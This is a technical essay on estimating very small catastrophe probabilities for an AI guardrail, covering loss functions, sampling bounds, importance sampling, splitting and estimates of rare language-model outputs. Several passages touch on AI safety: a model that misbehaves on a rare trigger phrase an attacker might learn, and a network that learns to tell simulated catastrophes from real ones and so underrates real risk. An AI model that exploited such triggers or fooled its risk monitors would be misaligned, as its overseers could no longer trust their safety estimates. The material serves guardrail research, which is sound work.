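Boosting loss is a gentler option, which Buja and colleagues derive from boosting, a method that combines many simple models. The loss is √[(1 − q)/q] after a catastrophe and √[q/(1 − q)] otherwise, so it is never negative. Its weight near zero is proportional to t^(−1.5), which makes it penalise underestimates and overestimates equally. They warn that it relies even more heavily than log loss on extreme probabilities and works no better than log loss for fitting linear models.

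Changing the loss also doesn't make the outcomes much more informative. Under log loss, distinguishing the running example's report of 10⁻⁷ from the correct 10⁻⁴ took about 55,000 test questions. Under boosting loss it takes about 43,000, of which four or five would end in catastrophe. The number falls only this much because boosting loss makes most of the noise 500 times larger, along with the average penalty.

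Training can also concentrate the weight around the guardrail's threshold, τ, which Buja and colleagues call tailoring. They expect it to help most with simple models that can't fit every probability well, and less with flexible ones. If all the weight were exactly at τ, the loss would be the same for every report below τ and would provide no gradient for training. The weight therefore has to cover a range, perhaps from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴. The Predictor may still make large errors outside that range, and new evidence can make those errors matter at the threshold. If τ = 10⁻⁶, reporting 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁹ makes no difference at first, but evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100,000 turns the two numbers into 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴, which are on opposite sides of τ.

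### Oversampling catastrophes and correcting the odds

Changing the mix of examples avoids many of these difficulties. Suppose a developer has records of ten million actions, of which 1,000 ended in catastrophe. The developer keeps all the catastrophes and a random sample of one in every 1,000 harmless actions, which leaves about 11,000 records. Catastrophes now make up about nine per cent of the data instead of 0.01 per cent.

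Selecting the data this way multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 1,000 for every kind of action. If π₀ is the fraction of harmless actions kept, the developer can undo the change after training with

corrected log-odds = model's log-odds + ln π₀

For an action with a risk of 10⁻⁴, the correct probability within the selected data is about 0.091, which is −2.30 in log-odds. Adding ln 0.001, or −6.91, corrects for the selection and gives −9.21, the log-odds of 10⁻⁴. If the model reports 0.08 instead of 0.091, the same correction gives 8.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is too low by a factor of only 1.15. In the original data, the same additive error of 0.011 would be 110 times the correct probability.

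The correction follows from Bayes' rule, so it works for a neural network as well as for a simpler model. But it requires that the chance of keeping a record depend only on the outcome. If the developer kept more of the harmless actions that looked suspicious, the odds would shift by different amounts for different actions. The correction also requires an accurate π₀. If the developer uses one in 1,000 when the actual fraction was one in 2,000, all the corrected odds will be twice as high as they should be. A collection of famous disasters has no known π₀, so the developer would need a separate estimate of how common disasters are.

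Including more questions about harm, as Bengio and colleagues require, needs no correction, unlike selecting records by their outcome. The correct answer to each question remains the same posterior probability however often the question appears.

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, calculates how much information the developer loses by discarding harmless cases. In logistic regression, which models the log-odds as a weighted sum of input variables, the loss is negligible if the remaining harmless cases still greatly outnumber the catastrophes. For a model that estimates only the overall rate, keeping ten harmless cases for each catastrophe increases the estimate's variance by about ten per cent, and keeping one doubles it. Wang also shows that training on the selected data and then correcting the log-odds is at least as precise as giving each remaining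 harmless case extra weight during training. Copying the catastrophes many times takes more computing power and can make the estimates less precise.

### Precision depends on the number of catastrophes

Discarding so much data reduces precision only slightly because most of the information is in the catastrophes. According to Wang's main theorem, the error in the estimated coefficients shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of events, not the total number of records. The same is true of a simple count. If n independent actions each have a catastrophe risk of p, the observed rate has a relative standard error (its standard deviation divided by p) of about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of catastrophes.

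| Expected catastrophes | Relative standard error | Actions needed at p = 10⁻⁴ | Actions needed at p = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 40,000 | 4 million |
| 25 | 20% | 250,000 | 25 million |
| 100 | 10% | 1 million | 100 million |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 million | 10 billion |

These figures are for a single overall rate. A guardrail has to estimate the risk of a particular action, and if 100 catastrophes are spread evenly over 20 kinds of action, each kind has five, which gives a relative standard error of about 45 per cent. Wang's theorem also assumes that the input variables don't change the order of magnitude of the risk. His example is phone calls by drivers, which may make accidents more likely without making them common. A guardrail has to identify actions whose risk is many orders of magnitude above average, so its training data may need to include more catastrophes than the theorem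 suggests.

Catastrophes with a common cause provide less information than the same number of independent ones. *Sparse network asymptotics for logistic regression* (2020) studies data on pairs, where observations of pairs that share a member may be related, and finds that this dependence slows learning further. Similarly, 100 failures caused by one faulty library may reveal little about other faults.

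Small numbers of catastrophes can also bias the estimates. King and Zeng (2001) studied how to correct the estimated coefficients and probabilities for this bias in logistic regression. Such a bias can arise even in a simple count. When the expected number of catastrophes is five, the logarithm of the observed rate is on average about 0.1 too low, even after excluding datasets with no catastrophes because the logarithm of zero is undefined. This happens because a count below the expected number lowers the logarithm more than a count equally far above it raises it.

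### Bounds on relative deviation

A developer may want a guarantee as well as a typical error, and Hoeffding's inequality gives an additive one for a single event. To be 95 per cent sure that the observed rate of a one-in-a-million event is no more than 5 × 10⁻⁷ too low, the developer would need about six trillion independent actions, because the inequality allows for as much noise as an event with a probability near one half would have.

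Relative deviation bounds take into account that rare events have less additive noise. A version based on Chernoff's inequality guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

p − observed rate ≤ √[2p ln(1/δ)/n]

The right side shrinks with the square root of p. Setting it to p/2 gives n = 8 ln(1/δ)/p, which is about 24 million actions for the same 95 per cent guarantee.

The calculation is for one event chosen in advance. If the developer uses the same data to choose among N possible guardrails, the bound has to hold for all of them, and ln(1/δ) becomes ln(N/δ). For a million guardrails, n rises to about 134 million. For a neural network whose parameters take up a billion bits, N is 2 to the power of a billion, and n rises to more than five quadrillion. Statisticians have more refined ways of counting the possibilities, but the bound still limits only the average risk of the actions a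 guardrail releases, and the risk of a single action may be far higher.

### Catastrophes that have never happened

The expected number of catastrophes in the records may be well below one, and the records may contain none. The total probability of all outcomes that haven't appeared in a sample is called the "missing mass". The Good–Turing estimate of it is the number of outcomes seen exactly once, divided by the sample size. If 50 kinds of fault each appear once in a million records, the estimate is 5 × 10⁻⁵. Its additive error is small in large samples, but when the missing mass is itself tiny, that doesn't ensure that the ratio of the estimate to the true value is close to one.

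In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015), Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no estimator can learn the missing mass to arbitrary relative accuracy for every distribution. For any estimator, there is a distribution on which the relative error stays above a fixed amount, with more than a fixed probability, at infinitely many sample sizes. Collecting more data therefore doesn't guarantee that the relative error will become negligible.

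The fixed amount in their proof is only one part in 10,000, and they did not seriously try to find the largest possible value. The theorem alone therefore doesn't rule out estimates that are right to within a factor of two. A simpler argument shows that no method can reliably achieve that accuracy with a sample size chosen in advance. Suppose an unseen fault has a probability of 10⁻⁶ in one possible world and 10⁻⁹ in another. In each world, there is at least a 99.9 per cent chance that the records of 1,000 actions contain no sign of the fault. Such records look the same in both worlds, so any estimate based on them must be wrong by a factor of at least about 32 in one of the two.

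A Bayesian predictor gets around this by making assumptions in its prior. Suppose a million independent actions have all been harmless. If the prior treats every catastrophe rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the posterior probability that the next action is catastrophic is about one in a million. If the prior strongly favours low rates (a beta distribution with parameters 0.01 and 1), that probability is about one in 100 million. A Predictor could match either posterior perfectly, but the data don't determine which is right.

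### What can stand in for missing catastrophes

Near misses are often common enough to count. Suppose 100 out of a million patches opened a serious security hole, and 25 out of 2,500 comparable holes led to a catastrophe. Multiplying the two rates gives a catastrophe risk of one in a million per patch. Their relative standard errors are about 10 and 20 per cent, which combine to about 22 per cent. Counting catastrophes directly over the same million patches would give an error of about 100 per cent, because the expected number is one. But the product covers only catastrophes that result from a security hole. If half of all catastrophes have other causes, the estimate is too low by a factor of two. The 2,500 holes must also resemble those the patches open.

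Simulation can supply as many catastrophes as the developer's computing budget allows. A Predictor can learn from them which circumstances make a catastrophe more likely, but the simulator's catastrophe rate isn't the real one, so the developer still needs a real base rate for the log-odds correction. The corrected odds will be wrong by the same factor as that base rate. If every catastrophe in the training data is simulated and every harmless action is real, a network can reduce its loss by learning to tell simulated cases from real ones. It would then give real actions a low risk however dangerous they were. Including harmless simulated actions makes this less likely.

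A predictor that knows the causal structure behind a rare event can calculate its probability from those of more common events. Suppose a patch corrupts the database once in 1,000 installations, and a backup fails to restore once in 1,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent, the chance of losing everything is the product of the two probabilities, or one in a million, even if nobody has ever seen it happen. About 100 examples of each failure would be enough to estimate that product to within about 14 per cent. But if the same fault causes both failures, the chance could be as high as one in 1,000. Assuming independence could therefore make the estimate a thousand times too low, and more data on each failure separately wouldn't reveal the error.

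Bengio and colleagues build this kind of reasoning into the Scientist AI. They require every future event to share a causal mechanism with some past event, so that old data can constrain new predictions. They also suggest running small experiments in which a prediction affects its own outcome and adding the results to the dataset. The Predictor could then learn how released predictions change events before a prediction does serious damage. The approach depends on a catastrophe being a new combination of familiar mechanisms, rather than working through one with no precedent.

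### Storing tiny probabilities

Even a well-trained network can report a small risk as zero because its number format rounds the output. Many AI systems use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant decimal digits. Its values just below 1 are about 0.0039 apart, so the largest is about 0.996. If the software stores the probability that an action is safe, anything above about 0.998 rounds to exactly 1. In the running example, the correct probability of 0.9999 and the reported 0.9999999 would both be stored as 1, which implies zero risk.

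The common 32-bit format has the same problem at smaller risks. Its values just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a risk of 10⁻⁷ rounds to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and a risk below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ rounds to zero.

Storing the probability of harm directly works much better, because both formats have closely spaced values near zero. In bfloat16, one in a million is accurate to within 0.4 per cent. Log-odds work for probabilities near both 0 and 1. The log-odds of one in a million are about −13.8, where bfloat16 values are 0.0625 apart, so rounding changes the log-odds by at most 0.031 and the odds by at most about three per cent. The software should calculate the loss directly from the log-odds, since converting them to a safety probability first would bring the rounding error back.

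A three per cent error is small compared with a thousandfold one, but it can affect a guardrail that limits the rise in log-odds. With a limit of 0.1 and values 0.0625 apart, the calculated rise can only be 0, 0.0625, 0.125 and so on. Two estimates that differ by 0.07 might round to values that differ by 0.125, so the guardrail would withhold an answer it should have released. A running risk budget, which may allow each release a rise of 0.001 or less, needs a finer format, such as 32 bits, in which log-odds near −13.8 are about one millionth apart.

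### Clipping hides differences below the limit

In the formal definitions of the Scientist AI's guardrail, Bengio and colleagues clip every probability to between ε and 1 − ε before converting it to log-odds. They require only that ε be between 0 and ½ and leave its value to the designer. This ε is separate from the one in the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, though both set a scale below which differences between probabilities have less effect.

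Suppose ε is one in a million. If the risk is 10⁻⁹ when the system withholds an answer and 9 × 10⁻⁷ when it releases it, the log-odds rise by 6.8. After clipping, both risks are 10⁻⁶ and the calculated rise is zero, so the system releases the answer. If the risk after release is 10⁻⁴, the calculated rise is 4.6 instead of 11.5. If ε were 0.01, clipping would set all of these risks to 0.01, along with the running example's 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁷, and the guardrail couldn't distinguish them.

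Clipping therefore adds an absolute threshold to a rule about ratios, because the guardrail allows any release that leaves the total risk below ε. A designer might want this, since the log-odds rule is otherwise too strict when the risk is very low. Setting ε to 10⁻⁸, for example, would allow an answer that raises the risk from 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁹. But the designer should then choose ε as carefully as the log-odds rule's threshold, rather than treat it as a technical detail for avoiding infinities.

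The definition of a dangerous Predictor uses the same clipping. If ε were 10⁻⁶ and running the system raised the total risk from 10⁻⁹ to 9 × 10⁻⁷, this would count as no increase under the definition.

Clipping during training can also stop a network from correcting an underestimate. Some software clips the reported probability before calculating log loss, so that a report of zero doesn't produce an infinite loss. If it clips at 10⁻⁷ and the network outputs 10⁻⁹ for an action that ends in catastrophe, a small change in the output doesn't change the loss. The slope is zero, so the network learns nothing from that catastrophe. Calculating log loss directly from the log-odds keeps the slope close to 1 in size without clipping.

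## Estimating a tiny probability by sampling

If a developer can simulate an action as often as they like, they can estimate its risk by running the simulation n times and dividing the number of catastrophes by n. As with records of real actions, the relative precision depends on the number of catastrophes observed, so if the true probability is p, getting a relative standard error of ε takes about 1/(pε²) runs.

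With a relative standard error of ten per cent, the estimate is still off by more than ten per cent about a third of the time. The Hoeffding and Chernoff bounds, which apply to simulated actions as they do to real ones, give the number of runs needed to make such misses rarer. Hoeffding's limits the additive error t of the observed rate p̂:

P(|p̂ − p| > t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

The multiplicative Chernoff bound limits the relative error directly. Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, use it in the form

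P(|p̂/p − 1| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−npε²/3)

With t = εp, the exponent in Hoeffding's bound contains p², while the exponent in the Chernoff bound contains only p. The number of runs required by Hoeffding's bound therefore grows as 1/p² instead of 1/p.

| Basis for the number of runs | p = 10⁻⁴ | p = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Relative standard error of 10% | 10⁶ | 10⁸ |
| Within 10%, 95% of the time (normal approximation) | 3.8 × 10⁶ | 3.8 × 10⁸ |
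| The same, guaranteed by Chernoff | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
| The same, guaranteed by Hoeffding | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |

Ahn and colleagues give the Chernoff bound as about 480/p samples, but their formula produces that figure only with a base-10 logarithm. The bound requires the natural logarithm, which gives about 1,107/p. In practice 480/p samples would still be enough, since the normal approximation puts the number needed at only 384/p.

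They also warn against the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A cautious designer might assume a risk of 1 whenever the estimate misses its target. A five per cent chance of a miss then makes the overall risk at least 0.05, far above one in a million. The chance of a miss therefore has to be about as small as p itself. The number of runs depends only on the logarithm of that chance, so reducing it from 0.05 to 10⁻⁷ raises the Chernoff figure from 1.1 billion runs to about five billion.

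### Stopping after enough catastrophes

These formulas require the developer to know p before choosing n. A developer who expects a risk of 10⁻⁴ and plans 11 million runs will see only about 11 catastrophes if the risk is actually 10⁻⁶, which gives a relative standard error of 30 per cent.

A stopping rule due to Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross fixes the number of catastrophes instead of the number of runs. For a relative error of at most ε, with a chance of at most δ of missing that target, the developer calculates

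h = 1 + (1 + ε) × 4(e − 2) ln(2/δ)/ε²

One method is to run the simulation until it has produced h catastrophes, then estimate the risk as h divided by the number of runs. If h is about 1,167, the estimate has at most a five per cent chance of being off by more than ten per cent of the true risk. The same guarantee takes about 12 million runs if the risk is 10⁻⁴ and about 1.2 billion if it is 10⁻⁶.

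The rule doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. At a risk of 10⁻¹² it would take about 10¹⁵ runs, and if catastrophe is impossible it never stops. A developer who stops sampling before the first catastrophe has at best an upper limit on the risk.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which catastrophes are common, and weights the results to undo the change. Suppose a software patch causes a catastrophe whenever network traffic is at least 4.75 standard deviations above average, and traffic follows a standard bell curve. The correct probability is about 1.02 × 10⁻⁶. The developer can estimate it in three steps:

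1. Draw traffic levels from a bell curve of the same width centred on 4.75 instead of 0. About half of them cause a catastrophe.
2. Give each draw x that causes a catastrophe the weight f(x)/g(x), where f is the correct density and g is the proposal's. Here the weight is e^(γ²/2 − γx), with γ = 4.75.
3. Give every other draw a weight of zero, and average the weights over all the draws.

Suppose the first four draws are 4.1, 4.3, 4.9 and 5.6. The first two count as zero, and the third and fourth have weights of 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. The average of the four is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is the right order of magnitude. Reducing the relative standard error to ten per cent takes about 540 draws, compared with about 98 million for plain counting.

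The best proposal is the correct distribution restricted to catastrophes. Every draw from it has a weight of exactly p, so a single draw gives p exactly. But a developer would already need to know p to calculate those weights. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, therefore judge a proposal by comparing it with this ideal one.

### What makes an estimator efficient

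A proposal that works when p is one in a million may fail when p is one in a trillion. *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, by L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, defines standards for how an estimator behaves as p shrinks. Let Y be the result of one draw, with mean p.

- **Bounded relative error** means that the standard deviation of Y, divided by p, stays below some fixed limit as p approaches zero. The number of draws needed for a given relative error then also stays below a fixed limit.
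- **Logarithmic efficiency** means that ln E[Y²] / (2 ln p) approaches 1, the highest value it could reach.

Plain counting meets neither standard. Its results are all 0 or 1, so E[Y²] equals p and the logarithmic ratio is always one half. In the traffic example, the ratio is 0.93 at one in a million and 0.96 at one in a trillion, and it continues towards 1. The relative standard deviation grows slowly, in proportion to the square root of γ, so the estimator is logarithmically efficient but does not have bounded relative error. The lack of a bound hardly matters to the developer, because going from a one-in-a-million risk to a one-in-a-trillion risk only raises the number of draws from 540 to about 810, while plain counting needs a million times as many.

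Both standards concern the actual variance, and the developer must estimate it from the same draws. L'Ecuyer and colleagues note that the variance is often harder to estimate than the probability. In one of their examples, a machine has two components of each of two types and fails when both components of either type are down. When their rarity parameter is 0.1, the machine's failure probability is about one in a million, and the sampler nearly always follows the most likely route to failure. About once in a trillion runs, it takes another route and returns a result 10,000 times too high. Those runs add only about 0.0001 to the relative variance but about 10,000 to the relative fourth moment, which determines how reliably the developer can estimate the variance. Making the sampler take that route once in 100 million runs instead solves the problem.

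Finding an efficient proposal is also hard in practice, so Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, study how estimates behave under suboptimal proposals. Software often learns the proposal from earlier random draws, which makes the proposal itself random. Tuffin and Ridder (2012), in *Probabilistic Bounded Relative Error for Rare Event Simulation Learning Techniques*, point out that the usual definitions don't fit this case.

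### How many draws a proposal needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, relate the number of draws to KL divergence. Let P_A be the correct distribution restricted to catastrophes and G the proposal. To get the ratio of the estimate to p close to 1, the developer needs roughly

n ≈ e^KL(P_A‖G)

The estimate is likely to be much too low with far fewer draws and accurate with far more. How many more are needed depends on how widely the logarithms of the weights vary.

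For plain counting, G is the correct distribution and the divergence is ln(1/p), so the formula gives 1/p draws. For the traffic proposal, the divergence is 1.59 nats, so the changeover comes at about five draws. Estimates only start to become useful around that number, and a ten per cent standard error takes 540 draws.

Beh and colleagues sharpen the result into an exact condition. The ratio of the estimate to p converges to 1 if and only if the weight of a typical catastrophe, drawn from P_A, becomes negligible compared with np, the expected sum of all n weights.

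They also show that a proposal with a low KL divergence can still give an estimator with infinite variance. In the traffic example, the bell curve closest to P_A is centred on 4.94 and has a variance of only about 0.04. Its divergence stays small however rare the event becomes, approaching 0.42 nats. But the curve is so narrow that it almost never produces traffic far above 5, and the weights there are large enough to make the estimator's variance infinite. The wider curve centred on 4.75 has a higher divergence but a finite variance. Beh and colleagues conjecture that plain counting may converge faster than the narrow proposal once there are enough draws for both to work.

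When many variables contribute to a catastrophe, the proposal also has to shift them in the right direction. Under the paper's formula, for a catastrophe probability of one in a million, a proposal of the original width that points 30 degrees away from the right direction needs about 21 times as many draws as one that points the right way. At 90 degrees, it has no advantage over plain counting.

### A stable estimate that is a thousand times too low

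Suppose the patch causes a catastrophe in two situations: when traffic is at least 5.2 standard deviations above average, which has a probability of 10⁻⁷, and when it is at least 3.72 below, which has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The developer knows only about the first and centres the proposal on 5.2. After 10,000 draws, the estimate is about 10⁻⁷ with a relative standard error of about 2.4 per cent, although the true probability is 10⁻⁴.

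These are the two probabilities in the running example, and more draws won't help, because each draw from this proposal has a chance of only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ of landing in the region the developer missed. If one did land there, its weight would be at least 10¹⁴, and the estimated "probability" would be in the billions. The method is unbiased, so its average over infinitely many repetitions is correct, but that average depends on draws too rare to see in practice.

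An unbiased estimate that can't be negative is much more likely to be far too low than far too high. By Markov's inequality, its chance of being at least a thousand times too high is at most one in a thousand, but the inequality doesn't limit its chance of being at least a thousand times too low, which here is almost 100 per cent.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that this happens generally for two-sided events of this kind. The estimator's true relative error grows exponentially as the event becomes rarer. Unless the number of draws also grows exponentially, the estimate settles near the probability of the tail the proposal covers, and the measured error remains modest.

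They also tested methods that search for a good proposal automatically. Their two-dimensional test problem has two "dominating points", each the most likely way for the event to happen in its own region. At one setting the correct probability was 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method fits a proposal in stages by making the event gradually rarer. When they restricted the proposal to a single bell curve, the method found only one of the points. Its estimates were about 50 per cent too low, although its reported relative error was usually below five per cent. It did well with a mixture of two bell curves.

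In this case, missing half of the probability made the estimate wrong by a factor of only two. But the error depends on how much probability the missing region holds, which we can't tell from the estimate. For the patch, a mixture of two bell curves, centred on 5.2 and −3.72, would bring the relative standard error down to ten per cent in about 940 draws, but we would have to know that the second curve was needed.

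### Which checks reveal a missed route

Chatterjee and Diaconis show why the estimated variance is a poor test of whether a sample is large enough. Suppose each draw is 100 flips of a fair coin, reweighted to represent a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The average weight should be 1, but nearly all the weight belongs to draws with about 70 heads, and a typical draw has 50 heads and a weight of 0.00016. A small sample therefore gives an average that is far too low, with an estimated variance close to zero. They also prove that, for any tolerance, a sample will probably pass the variance test by a size that depends only on the tolerance, however hard the problem is. The sample sizes in the proof are too large to occur in practice (about 2 × 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1), but the coin example shows the same flaw in small samples.

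They suggest instead checking the largest single weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples. If that share is below about one per cent, the sample may be large enough. This test detects the coin problem, but not a region that no draw has reached. In their counterexample, a proposal chooses evenly among N items, one of which holds just over half of the correct probability. If N is a million, 10,000 draws will miss that item 99 per cent of the time. All the weights are then equal, so the sample passes the test, but the estimated total is about half what it should be.

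The next table applies several checks to the patch, using 10,000 draws from the proposal that covers only high traffic.

| Check | Result | Reveals the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated relative standard error | About 2.4% | No |
| Repeating with new random numbers | Nearly the same estimate | No |
| Share of the largest weight | About 0.1% | No |
| Taking a tenth of the draws from the correct distribution | At least one low-traffic catastrophe, 10% of the time | Sometimes |
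| Calculating the weight of a known low-traffic catastrophe | Over 10¹⁴, against a total so far of 0.001 | Yes |

The fourth check would almost certainly work with a million draws, because 100,000 of them would come from the correct distribution and about ten would be low-traffic catastrophes. It can only find routes that plain counting would find with the same number of draws. The fifth check follows from the exact condition Beh and colleagues derived. It requires at least one example of the missed route, perhaps from an incident report, a red team or another search method, but it doesn't require an estimate of how common that route is.

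Disagreement between methods is another warning. Arief and colleagues simulated an automated car following a human driver for 60 seconds. The lead car's behaviour changed at random every four seconds. Plain counting found no crashes in 10,000 runs. The single-curve cross-entropy method and a form of multilevel splitting gave stable estimates, but two other methods gave higher estimates. Because those two methods could also underestimate the probability, Arief and colleagues concluded that the stable estimates were too low.

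Their own method aims for an upper bound on the failure probability. It trains a neural network on simulated failures and non-failures, then enlarges the region that the network labels dangerous until it is certain to contain every failure. Importance sampling then estimates the probability of the whole region, using one bell curve for each dominating point. A poor network makes the region larger than necessary and the bound too high, which is safer than a bound that is too low. The guarantee that the region contains every failure assumes that anything more extreme than a failure is also a failure. A fault that appears at moderately high traffic and disappears at very high traffic would violate this assumption.

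### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of stages, each common enough to count, and doesn't require a proposal distribution. Suppose a catastrophe requires a disturbance to pass six levels of severity, and one in ten disturbances at each level goes on to the next. The developer simulates 1,000 disturbances and finds that about 100 pass the first level. The software copies the ones that passed until there are 1,000 again and continues each copy with new random numbers. After six stages, the estimate is the product of the six observed fractions, which should be close to 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

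If the stages were independent, the relative variance of each fraction would be 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. For small errors the relative variances add up, so the total would be 0.054 and the relative standard error about 23 per cent. Reaching this precision would take 6,000 draws, compared with about 19 million for plain counting.

Real stages aren't independent, because the copies share ancestors. If 1,000 disturbances in the last stage all descend from three in the first, they contain much less information than 1,000 independent ones. The 23 per cent figure is therefore optimistic.

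Splitting can also miss a route to catastrophe. Suppose one in 10,000 of the disturbances that pass the first level leads straight to catastrophe by a different mechanism. This route has a probability of 0.1 × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁵, ten times that of the gradual one. But there is a 99 per cent chance that none of the first 100 survivors is on it, and if the copies change only gradually, they may never reach it. The estimate will then be about one in a million when the correct answer is 11 in a million. On the test problem with two dominating points, the splitting method that Arief and colleagues tried gave estimates that were 30 to 40 per cent too low.

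### Extrapolating from milder events

Sometimes a developer has a fixed set of measurements and can't simulate more. Extreme value theory estimates the chance of an event worse than anything in the data by fitting a curve to the worst cases observed. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which measurements exceed a high level u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) ≈ P(X > u) × [1 + ξ(x − u)/β]^(−1/ξ)

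Here β sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the tail thins out.

Suppose that 200 of 20,000 recorded outages lasted longer than 10 hours, and the best fit has β = 5 hours and ξ = 0.5. The estimated chance that an outage lasts longer than 1,000 hours is then 0.01 × 100⁻², or one in a million. If ξ were 0.4 with the same β, the estimate would be 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, almost six times lower. With 200 long outages, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so a difference of this size in ξ is common.

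Ahn and colleagues compared such estimates with plain counting at the 2025 Winter Simulation Conference. Even when the data came from a generalised Pareto distribution, so that the formula was exact, a widely used fitting method needed more samples than counting for probabilities of one in a million or higher. With a slightly different distribution, more than a billion samples weren't enough to bring the one-in-a-million estimate within ten per cent at any level u they tried. They concluded that plain counting may be preferable for probabilities as low as one in a million.

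That conclusion helps only a developer who can collect hundreds of millions of samples. A developer with 20,000 will probably never see a one-in-a-million event, so an extrapolation that is right to within a factor of ten may still be useful if the threshold is 1,000 times higher than the estimate. But the extrapolation gives no information about a catastrophe whose mechanism is absent from the data.

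Stronger assumptions greatly reduce the number of samples needed. If traffic follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation, the developer only has to estimate its average, and the formula in the same paper gives about 18,000 samples for the 4.75-standard-deviation event. But if the assumptions are wrong, the estimate can be far off. For data with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2, Ahn and colleagues calculate that a fitted bell curve gives a probability of about 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ of exceeding 16.3, while a generalised Pareto distribution fitted to the same data gives a probability about 1,000 times higher.

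### Averaging over sampled explanations

The Scientist AI can run into the same problems when it answers a single question. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the Predictor can either return its neural network's output directly or average over a small set of sampled explanations. In the second case, a learned component called the Explainer proposes statements relevant to the question, such as a sketch of how a fault might develop, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are to be true.

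Suppose one explanation has a posterior weight of 10⁻⁵ and implies that the patch will certainly cause a catastrophe, and every other explanation implies that the patch is harmless. The correct probability is 10⁻⁵, ten times the guardrail's threshold. If the Explainer samples explanations in proportion to their posterior weights, the chance that 1,000 samples all miss the harmful one is

(1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

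So 99 per cent of the time the average is zero and the guardrail releases the patch. In almost all the remaining cases the harmful explanation appears once, and the average is 10⁻³, which is a hundred times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but no single estimate is close to the true probability. It takes about 300,000 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the explanation at least once, and ten million to reach a relative standard error of ten per cent.

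Even in the less extreme case from the start of the running example, where the harmful hypothesis had a weight of 0.001 and implied a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, a set of twenty samples would miss that hypothesis 98 per cent of the time.

Bengio and colleagues intend the Explainer to propose statements relevant to the question, so it need not sample from the posterior. A question about harm could make it propose harmful explanations far more often than sampling from the posterior would, and importance sampling would correct for this by reweighting each sample. If it proposed the explanation with weight 10⁻⁵ a tenth of the time, each appearance would count as 10⁻⁵/0.1, or 10⁻⁴, and 1,000 samples would give a relative standard error of about 9.5 per cent.

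Two errors could still make the result far too low. The Explainer might never propose the harmful explanation, just as the traffic proposal never reached low traffic. Or the Explainer might propose it often, but the Predictor might give it a weight of 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁵. The average would then be a thousand times too low no matter how many samples the system took, because more samples reduce only random error.

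However, a guardrail can sometimes block a patch without estimating the average. If the system finds one explanation with a posterior weight of 10⁻⁵ under which catastrophe is certain, the total probability is at least 10⁻⁵, whatever the other explanations contribute. A designer could therefore have the Explainer search for the most probable harmful explanations and add up the contributions of those that are mutually exclusive. Provided the weights are right, the sum is a lower limit on the risk, so it can justify blocking the patch. A low sum can never justify releasing it, because the search may have missed an important harmful explanation.

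## Estimating how often a language model does something rare

A developer can run a language model on as many inputs as the budget allows and count how often it does something harmful, such as writing a security hole into a software patch. This gives the frequency of the harmful behaviour over a chosen collection of inputs, whereas a guardrail needs the probability that one particular action will cause a catastrophe.

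The frequency is useful to the guardrail when the model's behaviour can lead to the catastrophe. Suppose a coding model writes a serious security hole into one patch in 100,000, and one such hole in ten leads to a catastrophe. Before anyone looks at a given patch, its risk from this route is 10⁻⁵ × 0.1, or one in a million. The predictor should then update this estimate on evidence about the patch itself, such as an odd network call. The frequency must come from inputs like those the model will receive in use, and it doesn't cover catastrophes with other causes, such as a correct patch that exposes a hardware fault.

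Chance can come from the input or the output. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it always picks the token it ranks highest, the same input always gives the same output, so the developer estimates the share of inputs that lead to a failure. If it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, one input can lead to many outputs, and the developer can estimate how often that one input leads to a failure.

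### The problem as the Alignment Research Center posed it

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, set out the first version of the problem in October 2024. The developer specifies a model, a distribution of inputs that software can sample from, and a yes-or-no test of the output. The task is to estimate how often the answer is yes when yes answers are so rare that ordinary sampling would almost never find one.

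Estimating tiny probabilities matters because a failure that is rare in testing can become common later. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a certain phrase appears, and the phrase appears in one test input in a billion. A developer who tests a million inputs has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing the failure. If the phrase then becomes popular, or an attacker learns it, it might appear in one input in a thousand. With an estimate that could distinguish 10⁻⁹ from zero, the developer would have known that the failure was possible, but couldn't have predicted its new rate.

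Developers already use adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that cause failures and train the model on them. *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs*, a set of slides on Wu and Hilton's work, compares importance sampling to this practice because both need explicit examples of inputs that trigger the behaviour. The slides contrast importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which fits an idealised distribution to the model's activations (the numbers inside it) and calculates the probability of the behaviour under that distribution. Activation extrapolation can give a positive estimate even if nobody has found a triggering input.

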